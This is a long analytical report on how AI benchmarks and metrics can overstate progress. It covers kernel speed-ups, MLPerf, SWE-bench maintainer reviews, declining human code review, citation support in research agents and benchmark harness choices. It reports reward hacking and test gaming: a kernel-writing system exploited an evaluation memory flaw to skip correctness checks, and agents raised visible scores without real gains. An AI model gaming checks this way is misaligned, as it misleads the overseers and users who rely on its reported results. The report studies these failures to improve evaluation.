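In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels and repeatedly improve them. Sakana claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch, a standard software library, but outside analysts could not confirm the gains. The same month, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to a correction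 quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana apologised and began revising its results. According to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by Techmeme, its chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary results put the gain closer to 10% to 100%, which would make the kernels at most twice as fast.

A kernel can exploit memory by doing nothing. If the evaluation code has just computed the correct answer, and the new kernel's output occupies the same memory, the checker may read the old answer and accept it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among several tricks that passed the checks of KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used. In another, the model writes a new kernel but never calls it, and uses existing library code instead.

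The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A few of these can dominate an average. In a set of 200 tasks, two kernels that falsely appear 100 times faster raise the mean speed-up by about 1.

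The research organisation METR had found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so small that a wrong answer could fall within the allowance for rounding error. In others, the PyTorch version was needlessly slow, which inflated the speed-ups of even legitimate kernels. Each task also used a single input configuration, so a kernel could pass even if it worked only for that configuration. Lange and colleagues built a replacement, robust-kbench, that varies the inputs and starting values and times each kernel in several ways. On its tasks, their system reached speed-ups of up to 2.5 times for the forward pass, in which a model computes its output, and smaller ones for the backward pass, which training also needs.

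Later researchers have kept checking for false gains. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started from the fastest supposedly correct kernel in Sakana's public archive. A review rejected any kernel that gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, then moved to the next fastest. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* kept a set of realistic tasks hidden from agents that were optimising kernels and algorithms. Across thousands of runs with three frontier models, it studied cases where an agent improved the score it could see while its performance on the hidden tasks stayed the same or fell.

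Hardware limits provide another check on reported speed-ups. A GPU that can move three terabytes of data per second needs at least a millisecond to read three gigabytes from memory. If a kernel must read that much and is timed at a tenth of a millisecond, it has skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong. This check catches only implausibly large gains. Catching a false speed-up of 20% would still require a correctness test on inputs the kernel's author had not seen.

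### MLPerf's quality targets

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares the speed of AI hardware and software. Its basic rule is that a speed result counts only if the system also meets a quality target. The training benchmarks measure how long a model takes to reach that target. Google reports that in MLPerf Training v6.1, 640 of its chips trained a coding agent to the required accuracy in 18.02 minutes. The target was 0.69, and the model reached 0.765.

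The inference benchmarks measure how fast a system runs a model that has already been trained. In the stricter of the two divisions, entrants may quantize the supplied model but may not retrain or prune it, according to Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf*. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model that joined the suite in version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) set these targets:

| Test | Subject | Attempts per question | Required accuracy |
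|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 3 | 84.68% |

With eight attempts at each of AIME 2024's 30 problems, the target amounts to 199 correct answers out of 240. There are also limits on delay. In the interactive test, for instance, 99% of requests must receive their first token within two seconds.

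The rule stops entrants from gaining speed by rounding the weights so coarsely that the model can no longer solve the problems. It still allows useful savings. AIwire (2025) reported that the median speed on Llama 2 70B had doubled in a year, partly because more systems used a 4-bit number format, and that these systems still had to meet the accuracy targets. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, which covers the September 2026 round, also credits that format with part of a 5.58-fold gain since version 4.0.

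For GPT-OSS, MLCommons measures speed and accuracy on different tasks. It tests accuracy at high reasoning effort on the problems above, but speed at low effort on summaries of health articles. An entrant could therefore use accurate settings for the first test and faster, less accurate ones for the second. Two further checks guard against this. One repeats the GPQA questions with the system in its speed configuration. The other requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of the reference system's, so that a system can't gain speed by cutting its answers in half.

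But neither check measures the content of the summaries. A compressed model could leave a drug's side effects out of a summary and still pass if its science answers were good enough and its summaries were the usual length. The accuracy targets are also averages, so two systems that meet them can differ in which problems they solve and how consistently. A buyer planning to replace one with the other would still need to compare their answers item by item on the buyer's own tasks.

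## Passing tests, higher output and the work of reviewing

When a coding agent gets faster or cheaper, a team usually produces more code, and on most projects a person has to review that code before it is merged. Coding benchmarks that grade with automated tests don't include this step. Reviewers may reject a change that passes every test, and a team that doubles its output may also double its reviewers' work.

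### Would the project accept the change?

SWE-bench Verified, one such benchmark, tests whether an agent can fix 500 reported problems from 12 open-source software projects. In a study published in March 2026, METR had such fixes reviewed by maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests reject good work, and found that they did so for only one of the 27 problems involved.

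The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean a fix is bad, so METR adjusted the agents' results.

Suppose that 58 of an agent's 100 fixes pass the tests and maintainers would accept 23. The unadjusted gap is 35 points. But if maintainers accept only 68% of known good fixes, they would need to see about 34 good ones to accept 23 (23 / 0.68 ≈ 34). The adjusted gap is 58 − 34 = 24 points, so the pass rate still greatly overstates how many fixes maintainers would merge. These invented figures reproduce METR's average gaps of 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it.

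The adjustment depends heavily on those 47 human fixes. With so few, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted gap in the example would be between 15 and 29 points. The gap is substantial across that range, but METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected fixes that had passed the tests mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or didn't solve the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of fixes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly changed. This was because many fixes that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected for code quality instead.

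That pair of models shows a lag, but the evidence for a general lag is weak. Across all five models, acceptance improved more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release. The trend was reversed on scikit-learn.

The study shows a gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. It doesn't show that any model got worse, and METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable fixes. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its work after feedback, as human contributors normally can. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the comparison easier for the agents. The newest model in the study is about a year old, so the gap may be different now.

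### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

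The early users of AI were already much more productive than developers who didn't use it, so the study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares each developer's change in output with the change among colleagues over the same months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22. The developer's output has risen by a factor of 1.30 and the colleagues' by 1.10, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18, or an increase of about 18%.

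With many developers starting in different months, the same comparison becomes a regression:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Adoptedᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer i in month t, αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, δₜ accounts for anything that affects everyone in a given month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, so β is the average change in pull requests associated with using AI. It measures the effect of AI only if adopters' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount as their colleagues'. Adopters' output showed no upward trend before they started using AI, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

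The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Little changed on the date of the announcement. Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. In their main estimate, He and colleagues find that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not significant at the 5% level, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

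Simple gaming is unlikely to explain the rise in pull requests. People may inflate a number once it becomes a public target (Goodhart's law), and the easiest way to do that here would be to split work into smaller pull requests, yet the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. These checks don't show how much the additional code was worth.

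### Who read the additional code

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because the company had more developers submitting work. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The company closed the gap mainly with automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half of all pull requests continued to get a human approval with no comment.

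Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the workload:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with comments | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review had grown about ninefold.

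The overall figure for merge time also hid a continuing delay. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure then fell. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. The overall figure fell because more pull requests skipped that review.

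### Two readings of a flat revert rate

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, though we might expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of merging, developers whose change had the company's AI label were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than those whose change was unlabelled. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the difference in bug fixes mostly reflects busier developers.

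One reading is that review had become a bottleneck and the company was right to automate much of it. Half of all pull requests were already being approved without a comment, and some of those approvals may have added little but delay. Reviewers kept commenting on a growing number of changes, which is consistent with saving their attention for the ones that needed it.

The other reading is that the company lost a safeguard and its metrics didn't show it. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. AI also makes fixes easier to write, so developers may now repair changes they would once have reverted. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, so bug fixes rose from about 14% of the total to about 20%. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker records, so they couldn't tell whether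 the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, which seems right. But they didn't measure production incidents, undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. For gating purposes, the drop in human review coverage counts as a regression, though its effect on the software is unknown.

To choose between the readings, the company would need to trace each serious defect or outage to the pull request that caused it, then compare the rates for changes with and without human review. A simple comparison could mislead, because teams probably send riskier changes to people. It would be better to randomly send half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to a human reviewer as well. If 3% of automatically approved changes later caused a serious defect, and 2% of those a person also reviewed did, the company would need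 about 3,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It averaged 7,000 pull requests a month over the study, so it could collect enough fairly quickly, but would then have to wait for the defects to surface.

### What automated reviewers catch

How much the company lost also depends on how good its automated reviewers were. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using changes that had introduced bugs which people later confirmed and fixed. Their benchmark has 1,000 changes from 98 public repositories and 800 from one large company's private code. The AI reviewer gets the change and the surrounding code but isn't told that there is a bug. The bug counts as caught if one of the reviewer's five most serious comments identifies it.

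On the public code, the best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 and caught 71.9% of the bugs. It caught 79.6% of those that human reviewers had found before the change was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The 64.2% figure is a strong argument for automated review, because those bugs had already got past whatever review the project did at the time.

We can use the two rates to compare ways of reviewing. Suppose human reviewers would catch 50 of every 100 bugs. An AI reviewer working alone would catch 79.6% of those 50 and 64.2% of the 50 they missed, or 72 in total. Alongside the human reviewers, it would add 64.2% of the 50 they missed, for a total of 82. But Yang and colleagues found that performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the project. The last column shows the results if both rates were 25 percentage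 points lower.

| Bugs caught per 100 | Rates on public code | Both rates 25 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers only | 50 | 50 |
| AI reviewer only | 72 | 47 |
| Both | 82 | 70 |

On these assumptions, replacing people with an AI reviewer catches more bugs in one case and slightly fewer in the other, while adding an AI reviewer to human review catches more in both. The calculation covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it ignores false alarms. Every change in the benchmark contains a known bug, so the results don't show how often an AI reviewer would flag sound code.

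Automated reviewers are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught 47.7% of the public bugs, about 24 points less than Opus 5 five months later. The study of the company that doubled its output ended in April, so today's results probably overstate how well the reviewers it used performed. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required reasoning across distant parts of the code. The company's pull requests were getting larger, so this weakness may have mattered more over time.

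Adding an automated reviewer can also create work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared open-source projects' activity before and after they adopted the reviewer GitHub introduced in February 2025. Pull requests rose sharply at first, and so did the maintainers' workload. People's pull requests went through review faster, but those from automated accounts took longer. Later, people submitted fewer pull requests, while the increase from automated accounts continued.

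Xu and colleagues argue that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. If so, a tool that speeds up each review can still increase maintainers' total work. The slower reviews of automated accounts are weak evidence about coding agents, though, since most of those accounts follow fixed rules to do routine jobs such as updating dependencies.

### Review rates in open-source AI projects

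The fall in human review at one company may not be typical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured review in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They looked for traces of AI tools in each pull request, a method that misses much AI use. They also excluded 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The table shows the results for the remaining accounts. Its last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

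| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers seem to be letting more AI-written code through unread, but this finding depends on how repositories are weighted. When Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of pull requests, the median gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests is 8.1 points over the months studied. The gap disappears when they weight by the number of regular contributors.

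In an invented example, project A merges 900 AI-written pull requests and 100 others, and reviews 60% of each kind. Project B merges 100 AI-written pull requests and 900 others, and reviews 90% of each kind. Neither project reviews AI-written code less often than other code, but across the two projects combined, people review 63% of the AI-written pull requests and 87% of the others. The gap arises because the project with more AI-written code reviews a smaller share of all its pull requests. A team comparing a candidate with a baseline should therefore compare them within the same projects.

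The comment rate also needs careful interpretation. By June 2026 it had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with no sign of AI, and to 36% for those with signs of it. About two-thirds of the decline to 46% comes from larger pull requests. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, and reviewers commented equally often on pull requests with and without signs of AI. The additional lines may also need less attention, since the count includes generated files. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, and the evidence supports little more than that.

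The clearest loss of coverage involves the high-volume accounts. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged work roughly tripled. The decline was smaller, to 44%, in repositories that were active throughout. Excluding these accounts, coverage barely moved, at 77.4% in early 2024 and 77.0% in June 2026. (Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so we can't assume that AI wrote their code.)

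Open-source projects therefore largely kept up human review of ordinary contributions, unlike the company with the output target. This may be because maintainers often don't know the contributor and so have more reason to check the work.

### What reviewers say about the work

Counts of reviews and comments don't measure the effort they took. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. They asked those with enough experience how reviewing now compares with reviewing before colleagues began to write code with AI.

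| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Harder to keep up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| The author can't explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacks needed context | 20% | 47% |

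Although the burden of reviewing has grown, the last row is an improvement, perhaps because AI tools write fuller descriptions. Developers also reported fewer repeated mistakes, and 71% said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and purpose.

Among those asked about using AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the tools made things worse, because people with heavy workloads may be more likely to turn to AI, and we don't know how hard they would have found the work without it.

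These findings rely on people's memories, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Developers who were unhappy about reviewing may have been more likely to reply. The results can still help a team decide what to measure, particularly the complaint about authors who can't explain their own changes.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe that problem more generally, drawing on a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They distinguish a correct change from a reviewable one, which comes with enough explanation, evidence and human responsibility for a reviewer to work productively. Automated tests give a correct change the same score whether or not it is reviewable. If it arrives with no reason for its approach and nobody to answer questions, the reviewer has to work out what the author could have explained. Rahman and colleagues call this extra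 work reviewability debt.

### Measuring review burden

The most direct measure is the number of reviewer minutes per accepted change:

minutes per accepted change = total minutes spent reviewing / number of changes accepted

Total review time should include time spent on changes that reviewers reject. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes and reviewers accept 50, spending 15 minutes on each of those and 25 on each of the others. The total is 750 + 1,250 = 2,000 minutes, or 40 minutes per accepted change. Counting only the accepted changes would give 15 minutes and leave out the 1,250 minutes spent on rejected ones. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. If a maintainer could have written the change in 30 minutes, an agent that requires 40 minutes of review per accepted change saves no time.

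Teams often have timestamps, which measure elapsed time, but no record of minutes worked. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision, after allowing for author, month and size. Most of that time could be waiting, so the result shows a longer delay but not necessarily more effort.

Other measures are easier to collect, but each has a weakness:

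| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review rounds | Average number of times a change goes back to its author for revision | Falls when reviewers approve poor work or give up on it |
| Approvals without comment | Human approvals with no written comment / all changes with a human review | Rises when code improves and when reviewers stop reading |
| Human review coverage | Changes reviewed by a person other than the author / all merged changes | Counts a glance and a careful reading equally |
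| Comments per 1,000 lines | Human comments on the code / thousands of lines changed | Falls when the code becomes longer |

At the company with the output target, approvals without comment rose from about 56% of human-reviewed pull requests to about 69%. AI-written changes went through no more review rounds than others did. Rahman and colleagues, however, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Neither result shows which code is better, because the number of rounds depends on how strict the reviewers are as well as on the code they review.

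A team can compare a candidate with a baseline by having both attempt the same tasks and assigning the results at random to reviewers who don't know which version wrote them. No reviewer should see both solutions to a task, since the second would be quicker to understand. Review times vary a lot, so the comparison needs many reviews. If the standard deviation is 20 minutes, the team needs about 200 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good candidate adds less than five minutes of review time per change. At an average of 20 minutes each, that is more than 130 hours of work. A team that can't spend that much time could accept a wider margin or keep timing reviews after a limited release.

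Review time per accepted change can fall because people are approving changes unread, so the team should ask a second person to examine a random sample of approved changes carefully. If review time falls from 20 minutes to 12 and the second reviewer still finds serious faults in 2% of the sample, reviewing has probably become more efficient. If the figure rises to 6%, the team has saved time but let more serious faults through.

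## Tracing outputs and scores to their source

When a serious fault gets past review, someone has to find out where it came from, which is easier if the team has kept the provenance of its answers, changes and scores. An answer's provenance is the set of sources that support it. A change's provenance is the record of who or what wrote it and who approved it. A score's provenance is the model version, harness, task set and grader that produced it. A benchmark that checks only whether an answer is correct gives the same score with or without these records, so a candidate can gain points while losing all three.

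### Does the source support the answer?

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. To assess a citation, an evaluator checks whether the claim has a source, whether the source exists, and whether it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts a made-up web address and a real page that doesn't contain the claim as separate failures. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) first excludes sentences that don't need a citation.

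Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, have a language model split a report into single claims and compare each with the pages it cites. They then calculate two ratios:

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 60 of them, and the sources support 45 of those. Its faithfulness is 75% and its groundedness is 45%. If the agent deletes ten of the bad citations but keeps the claims, faithfulness rises to 90% while groundedness stays at 45%. A team therefore needs both numbers. Counting citations is a weaker measure because duplicate or low-quality sources can inflate the count, as *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) warns.

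A true statement can also carry the wrong citation, so checking whether a source supports a statement is different from checking whether the statement is true. In *ReportBench* (2025), 78.87% of the cited statements in OpenAI Deep Research's reports matched their sources, while models with web access judged 95.83% of the uncited statements factually correct. The uncited statements may have been easier to get right.

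Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models with three checks of increasing difficulty: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the specific claim. Their results include three pairs of successive versions:

| | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
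| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |

Support fell in two of the three pairs. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the two easier checks, links and relevance, improved while support dropped by 11 points, so a gate that tested only those two would have recorded an improvement.

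The amount of searching may explain part of these differences. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. They attribute the drop to information overload, but agents may also make more ambitious claims after a longer search. The researchers didn't score the reports' quality, so we can't tell whether the extra searching improved them in other ways.

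The exact levels are uncertain, partly because the published success rates are consistent with about 30 queries per model, not the 130 the paper describes. A citation at the end of a passage also counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, which probably makes some citations look worse than they are. On other benchmarks, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% for one group of systems and a best citation quality of 65% for another. These figures can only be compared within one benchmark.

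### Better coverage with weaker support

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) scores report quality and citation quality separately. Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research wrote the most comprehensive reports, with an average of 111 supported citations in each, but Perplexity's citations were accurate more often. This compares two products, so it doesn't show that either got worse.

Chen and colleagues provide a closer match to a baseline and a candidate. Each agent wrote a report, received a simulated user's request for one missing item, and revised the report. The researchers then tried two changes to the revision step. One turned the request into a detailed edit plan, and the other handed the revision to a separate model with web search. Coverage is the weighted share of required content that the revised report includes. These are the scores after revision, on 75 questions:

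| Agent and method of revision | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, usual method | 50.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 53.5% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| DR Tulu, separate model | 55.9% | 60.3% | 41.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, usual method | 46.3% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, edit plan | 52.2% | 48.3% | 23.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, separate model | 55.1% | 44.2% | 28.3% |

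With DR Tulu, an open-weight research agent, the separate model raised coverage by 5.2 points but lowered both measures of citation support. A team that judged changes by coverage alone would have chosen it. The edit plan improved all three measures, so coverage can improve without weakening citation support.

Chen and colleagues ran significance tests on changes in coverage but not on changes in citation support, so the evidence for the loss in citation support is weaker in that respect than the evidence for the gain in coverage. They also had a small model summarise each web page before the judge saw it, and a summary can omit the sentence that supports a claim.

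Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, found that three models improved their overall scores by 8 to 15 points and their citation quality by 5 to 10 after one round of advice on where to search more deeply. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash revised its reports without advice, its score for breadth and depth rose by 7.4 points but its citation score fell by 5.1. Whether this was a regression depends on the weights, because the citation score gives some criteria more weight than others and the unweighted share of citation criteria that the model met barely changed.

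Even when a page supports a claim, the model may have written the claim from memory and attached the page afterwards. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined whether training that rewarded correct final answers changed how often two agents did this. Across four datasets, the rate changed by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The interval for the largest change ran from −0.5 to 9.7, so a sizeable increase remains possible. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a worse effect from the same kind of reward, with models learning to retrieve evidence and then ignore it in favour of a guess. In both cases, the reward did not depend on whether the models based their claims on the sources.

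### Who wrote a change, and who approved it

An AI-authorship label marks a change that an AI tool helped to write. It may be a line in the commit message, a tag on the pull request or the name of the agent's account. An approval record shows which account accepted the change, when, and ideally the exact version of the code. With both, an investigator can trace a fault to the model and instructions that produced it, and to the person who approved the change.

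Labels that record which model wrote a piece of code can be missing or incomplete. A developer who pastes code from a chat window leaves no record of the model. When a team merges several commits into one, the line naming the tool can disappear. The label "AI" alone doesn't identify the model version or show how much a person rewrote.

Missing labels also distort comparisons, such as the one between labelled and unlabelled changes at the company that doubled its pull requests. Suppose half of a project's changes come from AI, and 4% of the AI changes cause a defect, compared with 2% of the human-written ones. If 40% of the AI changes lack a label, then for every 100 changes in the project, the unlabelled group contains 50 human changes and 20 AI changes. Its defect rate is (50 × 2% + 20 × 4%) / 70 ≈ 2.6%, so the gap appears to be 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.

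An approval record shows that an account clicked a button, which is weak evidence that a person read the code. The author may also have added commits after the approval. Teams can set their software to cancel an approval whenever the code changes, but no setting can establish that the reviewer paid attention.

In the running example, the share of changes with a traceable source fell from 95% to 85%. Suppose the company merges 400 of the agent's changes a month and then discovers a faulty instruction in one version of the agent's prompt. It can look up which traceable changes used that version, but it has to recheck every untraceable change by hand, which means 20 changes with the baseline and 60 with the candidate. If each recheck takes as long as the original review (20 minutes for the baseline and 29 for the candidate), the work grows from about 6.7 hours to 29 hours.

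### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting it off.

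| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, but the table shows that effort mattered far less than the harness. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still scored 34 points higher than its best Standard result and cost less to run.

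OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If OpenAI had changed these settings while introducing a new model no better than Sol, the score would still have nearly tripled, and the gain would have looked like an improvement in the model.

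Something similar happened in the coverage of Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had published the comparison itself. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in a sentence that doesn't name the harness. The gap splits into two parts:

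99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7)

The first bracket is the 54.9-point gain from Sol to Astra on the Standard harness. The second is the 37.2 points that Astra gained from the adapter. The split is possible only because ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses. Nobody could have worked out from the 99.9 and 7.8 scores alone how much of the difference came from the model.

The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and now reports both results with labels. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. It has an interest in the higher number, but the argument is reasonable for a customer who will run the model with those settings. A team that ships a new model and a new harness together can compare the old pair with the new pair, as long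 as the tasks and the grader stay the same, but it can't credit the gain to the model.

### How Meta presented Llama 4

The model that earned a score can also differ from the one released, without readers noticing. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, announced that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers (Willison reproduces the announcement in *Llama 4*). Developers could download a different version of Maverick. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta's entry had a name ending in "Experimental" and that LMArena didn't forbid customised models, but that readers weren't told the score didn't belong to the released model.

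According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had optimised the entry for human preference, and LMArena changed its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimised this one for chat.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, returned to the subject in a Financial Times interview in January 2026. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results." His senior position at Meta makes his account more credible, but he may not have seen the work first-hand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the original Llama. He was also leaving the company after disagreements with it.

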